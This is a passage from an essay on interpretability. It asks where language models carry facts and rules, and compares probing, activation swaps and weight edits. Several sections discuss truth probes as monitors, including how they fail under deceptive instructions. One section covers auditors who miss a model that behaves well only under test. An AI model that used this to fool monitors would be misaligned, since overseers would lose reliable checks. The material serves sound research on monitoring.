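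The outputs of a different set of heads depended more on the relation than on the format, and the researchers called the sum of these outputs a "concept vector". In Llama 3.1 70B, no head ranked in the top 20 for both the function vector and the concept vector. The researchers compared the vectors on prompts that mixed examples of opposites with examples of translation into French. When the word after these examples was "salty", adding the function vector from open-ended English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The function vector from multiple-choice questions mostly made the model produce an opening bracket, while the concept vector from the same questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 points.

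The concept vector is stable, as the distributed view requires, but it does not seem to cause the model's ordinary answers. It had almost no effect unless the relation was already present in the prompt, and Opiełka and colleagues think it may belong to a backup circuit. Function vectors are not the whole rule either, since other parts of the network have to supply the plural of "cat", and those parts may be the same in every format.

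### Capabilities and single facts

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, argue that capabilities have a fixed location in a network and individual facts do not. They tested three ways of locating facts, and the locations found for different wordings of the same fact overlapped by 37.3%, 32.7% and 7.2%. To locate capabilities, they split a dataset in half and identified the neurons with an unusually strong average influence on the answers in each half. In Llama 2 7B, the neurons identified from the two halves of a set of school mathematics problems overlapped by 96.42%.

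This comparison is unfair because the figures for facts come from single prompts, while the figure for mathematics is an average over hundreds of problems. Averages vary less than individual cases, so the overlap for mathematics would be higher even if facts and capabilities were equally localized. A fair test would compare two individual mathematics problems, or average over hundreds of wordings of one fact.

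The mathematics neurons overlapped by 92% with those for a second mathematics dataset and by only 15% with those for programming, but they overlapped by 40% with those for recognising emotions in text. Erasing them lowered accuracy on film reviews by 37 percentage points, but could not lower the model's score on the school problems, which was already zero. The neurons may therefore serve more general skills, such as understanding a question and answering in the required form. Even if we located mathematics as a whole, we would not know where the network carries a digit, because school mathematics involves many rules and facts.

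### From facts to rules

Findings about facts apply only partly to rules. A network has to learn each fact separately, since knowing the capital of France doesn't help it find the capital of Peru. If its training text presents a fact in many forms, it may learn several of them. A rule such as addition covers too many cases to memorise, even within a single context, so Elhelo and colleagues' results are no reason to think that models store sums one by one.

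Rules may be easier than facts to duplicate across contexts. Six copies of a mechanism for agreement would take up little room in a large model, while six copies of every fact would take up a great deal. If Boguraev and colleagues are right about frequency, a model can have separate mechanisms for two common contexts and, in a rare context, draw on the mechanism for whichever common one it resembles. These mechanisms may be of little use in a rare context that resembles none of the common ones, as with topicalization. If a model learned a rule against giving dangerous advice mainly in English conversations, the rule might fail for this reason in the middle of a long programming task.

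Elhelo and colleagues changed the format of the question, while Boguraev and colleagues changed the construction and always asked the model to continue a sentence. The change of format, rather than any difference between facts and rules, may therefore explain why their results differ. Opiełka and colleagues did change the format for plurals and past tenses, and the function vectors changed with it. A more direct test would be to train a direction for agreement on sentence completion, then use it without further training while the model answers multiple-choice questions about agreement or corrects someone else's mistakes.

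## Do reading, disrupting and editing find the same place?

To locate facts and rules, some of the experiments on reuse copied activations from one run to another, others switched off parts of the network, and ROME changed the weights. When two such experiments place a rule in different parts of a network, they may be testing different things.

The location of a rule can mean at least three things: where a researcher can read out the information the rule depends on, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural; where intervening on the activations changes the behaviour; or where changing the weights does. Finding one of these places doesn't tell us where the others are. In a house, for example, a display in the hall may show how much power the oven is using, removing a fuse in the cellar can turn the oven off, and an electrician can make it run cooler by altering the wiring at any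 of several points.

### Units, budgets and measurements

Even with the meaning settled, a claim about location is incomplete until it specifies the kind of part, such as a neuron or a direction, how many of these parts it allows, and what test they have to pass. The network that learned modular addition needs only five parts if we count frequencies, but hundreds if we count neurons. Counts of different kinds of parts are not comparable, so we can't say whether 16 attention heads are more local than 200 neurons.

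Researchers usually read information from a network's activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained to recover it. Most probes are linear. If a probe succeeds with ten neurons, those ten are enough to recover the information, but it may also be available from many others.

*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) shows that the result of an intervention can depend heavily on how many token positions it changes. Cheng and Zhang gave Llama 3.2 3B five examples of a task, such as capitalising words, followed by a new word. A probe at the last token of the final example identified which of eight tasks the examples showed with 100% accuracy. But replacing the activations at that position with those from another task never made the model switch tasks, in any of its 28 layers. When they replaced the activations at the output words of all five examples at once, in layer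 8, the model switched from repeating words to capitalising them in 94% of cases. Replacing one to three positions had no effect, and replacing ten had an effect in only 10% of cases.

The failure at single positions therefore suggests that one position is too few, not that the representation can't be localized. Success was also limited, averaging only 16.7% across all 56 pairs of tasks, with just seven pairs reaching 50%. The probe may have achieved its perfect score by detecting words rather than tasks, since an example of capitalisation ends in a capitalised word.

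### Information that the network does not use

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compared reading with intervention in a 12-layer vision transformer that counts up to ten black shapes in an image. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. An extra token, called CLS, belongs to no patch and supplies the final answer. This network counted perfectly on training and test images.

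Huang and Chang trained linear probes to read the count from the CLS token or from a patch that contained a shape. For the interventions, they used pairs of images, such as one with shapes A and B and another with only A. Although A is in both images, copying the state of A's patch from the first run into the second at the middle layers changed the answer from 1 to 2, so the patch must have carried some information about the rest of the image.

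| Token | Layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does a swap change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with a shape | Middle | Weakly | Yes |
| Patch with a shape | Final | Yes, above 90% | No |
| CLS | Middle | Yes, about 90% | No |
| CLS | Final | Yes | Yes |

Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the count moves through the network. In the middle layers, attention carries information from the patches to the CLS token. A probe can already read the count there, but information still arriving weakens the effect of any swap. By the final layers the transfer is over, so the patches no longer affect the answer, however accurately they show the count.

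The probes had to identify the exact count out of ten, whereas most of the swaps only had to change the answer from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1. When the patch came from an image with four shapes, the answer rose from 1 only to 2, which fits the probe result that middle-layer patches hold only a rough count. The probes were also trained on just 750 images for states with 768 dimensions, although that was enough in the final layers.

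The clearest result is that the final-layer patches contain an accurate count that has no effect, so a claim about where the network carries the count must also include the stage. This result is not evidence against localizability, because at each stage the causes are in identifiable tokens.

Language models show similar mismatches. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, which handles both images and text, a probe distinguished vision from language perfectly in all 32 layers, but intervening along the corresponding direction had its largest effect in layer 5. The causal effect was therefore easier to localize than the information, and the probe alone could not have located it. Models also differ in whether they use the information a probe finds. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language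 Models* (2026), linear methods recovered which category a thing belongs to in four models, but in one, Qwen3 14B, the directions they found had only weak control over the model's choice of words.

Sometimes a probe can read information that the model hardly uses. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, had Mistral-7B predict how 169 groups of people, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29, would answer opinion surveys. In one attention head in layer 11, groups that gave similar answers in real surveys tended to have similar activations. A probe on this head's 128 activations came 21–31% closer to the real answers than the model's own predictions did. But replacing the entire identity in the prompt changed the model's predictions by less than 2% of their error. Robbani found one clear causal pathway, but it involved a type of group for which the arrangement of activations was among the least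 accurate.

The result challenges the claim that information about groups guides Mistral's answers, but not the claim that this information is localizable, since it is unusually local in the model. If changing every word of the identity barely affects the output, the identity's internal representation cannot normally have much effect on it either.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose the layer that ROME edits, on the assumption that the best place to change a fact is where the model recalls it. Hase and colleagues, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption in 2023 on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact and layer, they computed

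tracing effect = (*p*(restored) − *p*(noised)) / (*p*(original) − *p*(noised)).

Here *p* is the probability of the true answer in each of the three runs of causal tracing. The restored run brings back the original outputs of five neighbouring feedforward layers, and a value of 1 means that this recovers the answer completely. They then used ROME to make the model give a false answer, and computed

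rewrite score = (*q*(after) − *q*(before)) / (1 − *q*(before)),

where *q* is the probability of that false answer.

Facts with a larger tracing effect in a given layer were generally no easier to rewrite there, which suggests that tracing does not show where to edit. In layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6% of the variation in rewrite scores. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

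These figures partly reflect how rarely ROME failed. The average rewrite score was 99% in layer 6 and above 96% in every other layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. This left little variation for the tracing effect to predict, and the 94.7% probably comes mostly from the contrast between the last layer and the rest. But they repeated the test with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variation on average. This left more to predict, yet the tracing effect still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most clearly when they edited the model to give the true answer despite noise in the subject's name, which is close to the situation that tracing creates.

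Hase and colleagues suggested that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, because information accumulates from layer to layer. If so, edits at many different layers could change the model's answer, and their success would not show where the original answer came from. They concluded that tracing and editing answer different questions, but they did not reject tracing as a way of finding where activations carry a fact. Their result counts against using one method to confirm the other.

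Hochman and colleagues, who found the backup routes for retrieving facts, offered another explanation in 2026. A model has to transform its representation of a name in several steps before it can answer, so an edit may succeed because it alters a step the answer depends on, wherever the fact is stored. Their experiments support the idea of several steps. Replacing the name's state at the end of the main path with another name's made the model fail in more than 99% of cases, so that state is necessary. But when they supplied only the right name's finished state and gave the earlier layers the wrong name, LLaMA still failed in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56%, which suggests that the models often needed information from the earlier steps too.

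They did not test the explanation by editing weights, and it doesn't fit the GPT-J results well. ROME worked in GPT-J even at layers 17, 21 and 25, whereas the main paths in LLaMA and Qwen usually end before layer 10. If edits worked only at necessary steps, editing most late layers should have worked poorly, unless GPT-J retrieves facts very differently. Overriding is a simpler explanation for the results at those layers.

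### Edits at random attention heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined a general behaviour, truthfulness, in Alpaca. Earlier researchers had trained a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to tell true answers from false ones, then added a fixed direction to the outputs of the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. This made the model more truthful. Wang and Veitch confirmed that the edit worked much better at those heads than at 16 random ones. On its own, this looks like good evidence that the 16 heads carry truthfulness.

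But a fixed direction may be far from the best edit that is possible at a given place. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the edit itself, so that the model came to prefer true answers to false ones. Their edit is a small change to the weights, and its effect is to add the following vector to the residual stream:

(**a** · **o**) *W***b**.

The vector **o** contains the outputs of all the heads in a layer, and the matrix *W* maps them into the residual stream. Training finds **a** and **b**, and **b** has to be zero except at the chosen heads.

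With the best edits, editing 16 random heads often worked as well as editing the 16 that the probes had picked out, and about as well as editing every head. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them matched the full edit, and none of the five had a high probe score.

However, an edit at one head is only partly local. The vector **b**, which determines where the edit puts its result, is restricted to that head, but the vector **a**, which determines when the edit acts and how strongly, covers all 32 heads in the layer. An edit at a random head can therefore use information from the other 31.

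Wang and Veitch are still right that a successful edit at some place is little evidence that the behaviour comes from there. It becomes evidence only if equally large edits elsewhere do worse. They also conclude that no single location is responsible for truthfulness, but this is harder to establish by editing. If training can make a model truthful through five heads, the model need not have already represented truth in those heads.

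This weakens one of Budding's arguments, because she cites successful edits as evidence that models represent facts. If an edit changes the answer to every rewording of a question, all those answers depend on the edited layer afterwards, but they need not have had a common cause before. If a network held a separate answer for each wording, like the entries on Evans's list, an edit that overrode them all would give the network a common factor it had lacked. An interchange intervention is a better test because it uses only states that the network produces by itself.

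### A direction for truth

A probe for truth would help people monitor language models, since it might reveal when a model outputs a statement it represents as false. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets four requirements for calling an internal state a belief, including accuracy, coherence and use. Accuracy means the probe's readings are mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer. Coherence means the readings are consistent, so a statement and its negation aren't both read as true. Use means the model relies on the state to produce its output.

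The fourth requirement, uniformity, is that the same representation of truth, read in the same way, must work for different subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. A direction that meant "true" for cities and "false" for numbers would fail. Uniformity comes in degrees, from a single direction in one layer that stands for truth in every sentence to no consistent direction even within a narrow subject. Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to lie somewhere in between.

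Herrmann and Levinstein require uniformity because people cannot make much use of a representation if they don't know where to look for it. How uniform a representation counts as therefore depends on the methods available. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that probes worked better in later layers for logically complex sentences. If researchers could use a theory to predict which layer to read for each sentence, and the method worked across many subjects, Herrmann and Levinstein would count the representation as highly uniform. Such a theory would be a selection condition, so the uniformity requirement is compatible with the context-varying view.

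Early truth probes did badly on this requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein tested a probe that Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023. It was more than 80% accurate on common facts, but accuracy fell to 40–60% when they added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

An invented example shows one way this can happen. Suppose one activation, *p*, is 1 if the things mentioned in a statement belong together, as Paris and "the capital of France" do, and −1 if they don't. Another activation, *t*, is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. In statements without "not", *p* and *t* always agree, so a probe trained on such statements may rely on *p*. If it does, it will be wrong about every negated statement, even though *t* represents truth in the same way in both kinds of statement. This failure would be evidence of a problem with the probe's training data, not evidence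 against uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein's result is harder to explain this way, because accuracy stayed low even when they trained the probes on some negated statements. But they tested early probes on models that are now old.

Later research has dealt with some of these problems and found others. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 2024 Bürger and colleagues identified a truth subspace that takes negation into account. In 2025 Long and colleagues found that instructing models to deceive changed their representations related to truth. A linear probe could still predict the model's answer under truthful, neutral or deceptive instructions, but predicting an answer is different from detecting whether it is true. Sahoo and colleagues showed in 2026 that very accurate probes may be relying on the format of the task. Probes can also transfer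 successfully, as in work by Gilg and colleagues, cited by Robbani, where probes for a model's preferences carried over between opposed personas.

Tiwari and colleagues tested the truth probe of Bürger and colleagues on Gemma 2 9B under deceptive instructions. They used a sparse autoencoder, which represents each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, here 16,384. They compared the 100 directions closest to the probe's with the 100 to which the model's choice between "True" and "False" was most sensitive. The two sets shared only 12 directions, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

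When the researchers then removed directions on both lists, 13–27% of the model's answers changed, depending on how many directions they removed. Removing directions that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The gap was smaller, 12.2% against 8.5%, when they chose the directions on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. Part of the gap is also expected, because the directions on both lists had to score well for influence on the answer. The probe as a whole identified something the model uses, but its weights were a poor indicator of which parts of the signal mattered.

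An intervention can also mislead us about what a subspace represents. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* describes a subspace that seemed to represent whether arithmetic was correct. Intervening on it could correct three language models' wrong judgments. But on new examples, a probe on this subspace predicted the model's answers perfectly but did no better than chance at predicting whether the arithmetic was correct. The subspace was a localized cause of the model's answers, but it was wrong to label it "truth".

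### Using a probe in another context

A probe used only to monitor a model does not need to find causes. In the counting network, the final-layer patches had no effect on the answer, but they still showed the count accurately. If further training changes how the network counts, however, this copy of the count may stop matching the one the network uses, and the mismatch will not show in the outputs because they do not depend on the copy.

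The operator also has to know what the probe detects. A probe for truth and a probe for the model's own answer give the same readings on questions that the model answers correctly and honestly, so a good score on those questions can't distinguish them. Their readings differ when the model is mistaken or lying, and a probe that follows the model's answer will then label a false answer as true.

High accuracy in one context is therefore weak evidence about another. The operator should hold back whole contexts, such as a language, a question format or a set of deceptive instructions, rather than just a few examples from the original dataset, and check the probe there against known answers. This can't cover cases where nobody knows the right answer, which is where Herrmann and Levinstein hoped a uniform representation would be most useful, but success in several held-out contexts at least makes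 success in the next one more likely. Without such tests, when the probe flags nothing, the operator can't tell whether the model is behaving well or the probe has stopped working.

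## What each looser definition costs

An operator who tests a probe in English and then relies on it in French assumes that what holds in English will also hold in French. The claim that a network has a rule supports more assumptions of this kind under some definitions than others, so we can compare the definitions by counting the untested cases each one lets us predict from the tested ones.

### Counting predictions

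The following calculation uses an invented example based on Evans's language. The predicate *F* occurs in ten sentences, *Fa* to *Fj*. An engineer has retrained a network on this language, and nobody knows whether the network now assigns *F* the meaning "bald" or "tall". Suppose that *k* mechanisms each handle an equal share of the ten sentences, and that each mechanism assigns *F* a single meaning throughout its share.

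If the engineer knows which mechanism handles which sentences, she can test one sentence per mechanism and infer the rest. With *k* mechanisms, she runs *k* tests and predicts the other 10 − *k* results. If there is only one mechanism, she can test *Fa* and infer the results for the other nine sentences. If there are ten, as in Evans's list theory, she has to test every sentence.

She can predict less if she knows only how many mechanisms there are. Suppose there are two, and the network reads *F* as "bald" in the first five sentences she tries. One mechanism may have handled all five. If the network reads *F* the same way in the sixth sentence, she knows that both mechanisms read it as "bald", because neither handles more than five sentences. She can then predict the last four. With *k* mechanisms, she can predict 10/*k* − 1 sentences if all her tests agree.

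| Mechanisms (*k*) | Sentences per mechanism | Predictions if she knows the groups | Predictions if she doesn't, and all tests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A single neuron and a fixed subspace both belong in the first row, so the engineer loses none of these predictions by accepting a pattern spread over a whole layer. If she accepts a second mechanism, she loses one prediction if she knows the groups and five if she doesn't. In a larger language, the number of mechanisms hardly matters as long as she knows the groups. For example, with 10,000 names in two known groups, she can run two tests and predict the other 9,998 results.

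Suppose we add an eleventh name, *z*, for Zoe. If one mechanism reads *F* wherever it occurs, the claim already covers *Fz*. If there are two mechanisms and the engineer knows their sentences only as two lists of five, *Fz* is on neither list. Even if both mechanisms read *F* as "bald", a third might handle the new sentence, so we can't use the claim to predict anything about *Fz*. The same is true for every *k* above 1.

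A selection condition restores the prediction. Suppose one mechanism handles names of up to four letters, such as John, and the other handles longer names, such as Harry. The first mechanism should then handle *Fz*, and the engineer can test whether it does.

If we know only how a network behaves, a correct reading of *Fa* is no reason by itself to expect a correct reading of *Fb*, because the network may have memorised a list. We would need some other reason to expect it, such as the network being too small to store the list. Finding an unrestricted causal mapping between the rule and the network adds no evidence, because Sutter and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, one exists whenever the outputs are right.

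### Jade

The count depends on a general principle about evidence, which Kim (1992) explains in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* using the example of jade. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose people have examined millions of pieces of jade, all of them green, but every piece was jadeite. They have strong evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite. Kim concludes that "jade is green" is two laws joined together, and that evidence for one does not support the other.

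*Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (Block 1996) gives a medical example of what goes wrong if we ignore this. Suppose ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with arthritis. Each of them also has "arthritis or lupus". If these cases supported the claim that ibuprofen helps people with arthritis or lupus, they would also support the claim that it helps people with lupus, although nobody in the data has lupus.

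Kim answers the objection that any kind can be divided in two by arguing that a division matters only if the two groups differ in relevant ways. All emeralds are either African or non-African, but emeralds from different continents are alike in those ways, so green emeralds from Africa are good evidence about emeralds elsewhere.

The same test applies to a network's mechanisms for agreement. If the network uses unrelated mechanisms for English and French sentences, a thousand correct English verbs are evidence only about the English mechanism. If it uses slightly different neurons in the same way for two samples of English sentences, the samples differ only as African and non-African emeralds do, and evidence from one carries over to the other.

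Kim allows that a single system may have alternative mechanisms for the same state. He also points out that anyone designing such a system has to control both when the state occurs and when it does not. This matters for correcting a model, because an engineer who knows one mechanism that produces dangerous advice can make the model give it, but she has to know all the mechanisms to prevent it.

Kim proposes making narrower claims, such as separate theories of human and reptilian pain. Likewise, researchers could claim that a model has one agreement rule for English and another for French. Kim concedes that the groups these claims cover might be too small to be worth studying. This happens in the language Evans describes when each sentence has its own mechanism.

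### Fodor's reply

Kim thought his argument ruled out a general science of pain. Even if we found that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious, he saw no reason to expect the same of Martians whose brains are wired differently.

According to Block, Fodor objected in his 1997 reply that jade and pain differ. Only jadeite and nephrite can be jade, but the list of possible physical bases for pain is open, since there could be creatures with silicon brains that feel pain. Block thinks this strengthens Kim's argument, because it is even harder to draw conclusions about an open list than about a closed one.

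Loewer (2009) reports in *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?* that Fodor also held that evidence supports a claim under a particular description. Observations might support a law about pain without supporting the same law about "physical state 1 or 2 or 3", even if the two descriptions apply to the same creatures. Kim had already answered an earlier version of this point by saying that it identifies a problem without solving it. That seems right for networks too. Using the word "agreement" for both languages does not tell us whether success in English is evidence of success in French.

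Fodor's other, more useful point is that sciences such as psychology and economics find reliable regularities even though very different physical processes produce them. In a passage that Loewer quotes, Fodor admits that he cannot explain this: "I don't even know how to think about why."

Training at least partly explains why different mechanisms in a network can produce the same pattern of behavior. Loewer recounts a story Fodor liked to tell, in which God gives the angels a list of psychological laws and asks them to find a physics that produces those laws. Training is somewhat like this, because developers specify which outputs are good and the training procedure finds mechanisms that produce them. If training rewarded correct verbs in both English and French, the model should get both right, even if its two mechanisms have little else in common.

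Block gives a more general explanation. Natural selection, learning and deliberate design all push different mechanisms towards the same results, and the laws of nature limit the ways of achieving them. He distinguishes properties that arise this way from peculiarities of a particular mechanism. His examples of such properties include how animals and people generalize from one stimulus to another. The psychologist Roger Shepard found that the probability of responding to a new stimulus as if it were a familiar one falls exponentially with the psychological distance between them. This holds for pigeons looking at colours and people listening to Morse code, and Block would expect it in other evolved creatures.

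Some people who have lost a hand feel a touch on the missing hand when something touches their cheek, because the brain areas for the hand and the cheek are next to each other. We have little reason to expect this peculiarity in a creature whose brain is arranged differently.

Block concludes that whether something is a single kind is a matter of degree and depends on which property we want to predict. Applied to networks, this suggests that Fodor's view fits correct outputs in contexts that were common in training, because training pushed every mechanism towards producing them. Kim's view fits whatever training did not select for, such as the mistakes a mechanism makes on strange inputs or its reaction to an edit. For instance, Elhelo and colleagues could disrupt a model's answer in one question format while leaving its answers in other formats almost intact.

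People who monitor or correct models mostly need predictions of the second kind. Training can explain agreement between two contexts only if it covered both.

### Predicting mistakes on new inputs

If a claim about a mechanism supports predictions, researchers should be able to use the mechanism to predict when a model will fail. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this directly, mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used five tasks:

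- saying whether a price falls within a range, the task used earlier with Alpaca
- naming the recipient in sentences like the one about Mary and John
- recalling facts, from a dataset called RAVEL
- answering multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, from a test called MMLU
- following instructions, in a task called UnlearnHP.

The researchers tried to predict whether the model's answer to a question was right without looking up the correct answer. They compared three main approaches, including the model's confidence (the probability it gave to its own output) and an ordinary probe trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the last token of the prompt.

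The third approach, called counterfactual simulation, used the subspaces that distributed alignment search had found for the variables of a simple model. In the recipient task, the main variable is whether the recipient is the person named first or second. The method works in four steps:

1. Run the model on the new sentence, and record its answer and its state in the subspace.
2. Work out from the answer which position the subspace should represent.
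3. Insert the recorded state into runs on several older sentences that the model is known to handle correctly.
4. Check whether the model now gives the name in that position in each older sentence.

The score is the share of swaps that give the predicted name. A high score means the model has computed the variable in its usual way, so its answer to the new sentence is probably right. A variant uses the probability of the predicted output instead of counting successes.

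For each task, the researchers made two altered versions that should not change the answers, such as by adding typos or translating part of the prompt. They chose alterations that lowered the model's accuracy. For example, a different currency format lowered accuracy on prices from 96% to 91%, and names from another language lowered accuracy on recipients from 98% to 83%.

Each method's result is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. For four of the tasks, the table shows the best result among each approach's variants.

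| Task and version | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, original | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| Price range, new currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Recipient, original | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| Recipient, names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Exam questions, original | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
| Exam questions, distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
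| Instructions, original | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.919 |
| Instructions, rephrased | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

The ordinary probe was the best of the three methods on the original price task. With a new currency format, it did little better than guessing, while counterfactual simulation's score fell by only about 0.05. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten altered versions, and across all ten it improved on earlier methods by an average of 13.84%.

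The advantage was smaller where the researchers knew less about the mechanism. On the original exam questions, counterfactual simulation did slightly worse than confidence. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because subjects such as international law and abstract algebra share only the multiple-choice format, so a simple model of the task leaves out most of what the network does. On the rephrased instructions, counterfactual simulation's lead over confidence was within the margin of error. When the researchers lengthened the instructions instead, one confidence measure scored 0.931, compared with 0.860 for counterfactual simulation.

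The results for recipients also bear on the context-varying view, because most of the right answers seem to have come from the original mechanism. If the model had often handled unfamiliar names correctly through a second mechanism, the swaps would have failed on many right answers, and the method could not have scored 0.997. But the changes were modest, and the study did not test whether single neurons or unrestricted maps would have predicted as well. It shows that subspaces with a known causal role predict better than confidence or ordinary probes.

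Subspaces where interchange swaps worked more reliably generally predicted the model's mistakes better. But in some early layers, swaps worked very well and the predictions were still poor. Huang and colleagues think the model easily computes these early variables whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Predicting mistakes therefore requires looking at a step the model gets wrong.

### Mappings that extend to new inputs

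These results support Geiger, Harding and Icard's argument that an algorithm explains a network well only if it helps us predict what the network will do in new circumstances.

Their example is a child who has learned the "same relation?" task with pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. Suppose we say she succeeds by checking whether each pair matches and then comparing the results. If she can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, we should expect her to succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, the internal state that seemed to mean "the second pair matches" means at most that the pair matches within some narrower range of objects.

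For the prediction to succeed, the child has to turn the arrows into input that her existing method can use. A network has to do the same with a new currency. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that this is likely only if the mapping uses states that play a role in how the system works. A mapping that amounts to a table of known inputs has no entry for arrows. This is a practical reason to reject such mappings, even for someone with no philosophical objection to them.

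### The cost of being too strict

The stricter definitions support more predictions when they apply, but they also lead people to deny that a network has a rule when it does. For example, some researchers had argued that tasks like the "same relation?" task require a system that manipulates symbols, and that neural networks could not generalize in the right way. The networks that Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained on this task did generalize, although researchers could see how only after applying a rotation.

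Someone who inspected these networks neuron by neuron could easily have concluded that the sceptics were right about the mechanism. A strict localist would have had no reason to expect the networks to succeed with new objects, even though they had a stable pattern that made this success predictable. In the example of Evans's language, the localist treats a network in the first row of the table as if it were in the last, and so misses nine correct predictions.

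Insisting on one mechanism is also too strict when researchers know of two and can tell which one will operate. An engineer who does this gives up eight correct predictions because she can't get a ninth.

A definition that is too loose can be as dangerous as one that is too strict. Suppose auditors want to know whether a model has a rule of behaving well only when it seems to be under test. If they count only a single neuron as evidence, they may search every neuron, find nothing and approve the model, even though a fixed pattern across a layer carries the rule. If they instead want to confirm that a model has a good rule, an overly loose definition may lead them to credit it with one that fails in the first unfamiliar context.

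### Description length as a common measure

It would help to have one measure that counts against both mistakes. One candidate is description length, the amount of information needed to state an account in full. The account has to include everything it relies on:

total length = rule + mapping + selection condition + exceptions.

Suppose the predicate *F* has 16 possible meanings, so specifying one takes 4 bits (four yes-or-no choices). If a single mechanism handles all ten sentences, we can state how the network interprets *F* in 4 bits, whereas listing a separate interpretation for each sentence takes 40.

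With two mechanisms, the two readings take 8 bits. There are 126 ways to split ten sentences into two groups of five, and specifying one takes about 7 bits, so the total is 15 bits. With five mechanisms, the total is about 30 bits. Each new name adds no bits with a single mechanism, about 1 bit with two, and 4 bits with the list. A selection condition such as "names of up to four letters" also takes some bits to state, but it doesn't get longer as the language grows.

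If a network has a rule and we deny it, we are left with a list that is longer than necessary. If we accept an unrestricted mapping, the rule is short but the mapping is very long, because for Evans's language it has to contain the right result for each of 9,900 mixed pairs. The loosest definition gives a short description only if we don't count the mapping.

This measure also shows why the strict view is attractive. Picking out one of the 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B takes about 19 bits, and picking out the 200 that largely control agreement takes about 2,500. A subspace can take far more. Each limit check in Alpaca occupied at least 200 of 4,096 dimensions, and specifying a subspace of that size takes 200 × (4,096 − 200) numbers, or nearly 780,000. If a single neuron is enough, a researcher should therefore prefer it to a larger set or a subspace.

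The description of a subspace stays the same length however many prompts it covers, while an unrestricted mapping may need new entries for each new input. A long mapping is justified if it works for far more inputs than researchers used to find it, which is another reason to test mappings on new inputs and in new contexts.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a reason to expect shorter accounts to predict better. They cite evidence that people and neural networks learn and generalize in ways that favour short descriptions. If so, a short account of a task is more likely to resemble what the network has learned. They mention the idea only briefly and don't offer a way to calculate description lengths for a large network.

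Which account is shorter also depends on the vocabulary, just as whether researchers found a linear code in the Othello model depended on how they labelled the pieces. Researchers should therefore use the same vocabulary for both accounts, but they may still overlook a shorter one in terms they haven't considered.

### What each claim commits people to

Researchers can avoid much of the disagreement by saying which kind of claim they are making. The table below uses subject-verb agreement as an example rule, and its layers and mechanisms are invented. Researchers who have found several mechanisms but no selection condition can use only the last row's wording, together with a list of the contexts they have tested.

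| Definition | Wording it justifies | Evidence it needs | What it predicts in new contexts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One component | "This neuron in layer 8 carries the agreement rule." | Swapping the neuron's state changes the verb as predicted in every kind of sentence tested, and equally large changes elsewhere do worse. | The same neuron will control the verb. | A context in which the model follows the rule while the neuron is idle. |
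| One fixed subspace | "A fixed pattern in layer 8 carries the agreement rule." | Swaps work in contexts that researchers did not use to find the pattern, and the part that affects the verb also varies in normal runs. | The same pattern will control the verb, and mistakes will be more common where the pattern is missing. | A context in which the model follows the rule but swaps in the subspace have no effect. |
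| Several mechanisms with a selection condition | "The model follows the agreement rule through one mechanism in statements and another in questions." | Researchers state the condition before testing, and swaps work for each mechanism on new sentences. | Whether the sentence is a statement or a question determines which mechanism will operate. | A question that uses the mechanism for statements, or a third mechanism. |
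| Any causal mapping | "Some mapping makes the agreement rule a correct description of the model." | The outputs are right, and the network meets some general conditions. | Nothing beyond correct outputs, unless the mapping also works on new inputs. | Wrong outputs. |
| Behaviour alone | "The model conforms to the agreement rule on sentences like those tested." | The model gives correct verbs in a large and varied set of new sentences. | Correct verbs in similar sentences, but nothing about the effects of edits or damage. | Frequent mistakes in similar sentences. |
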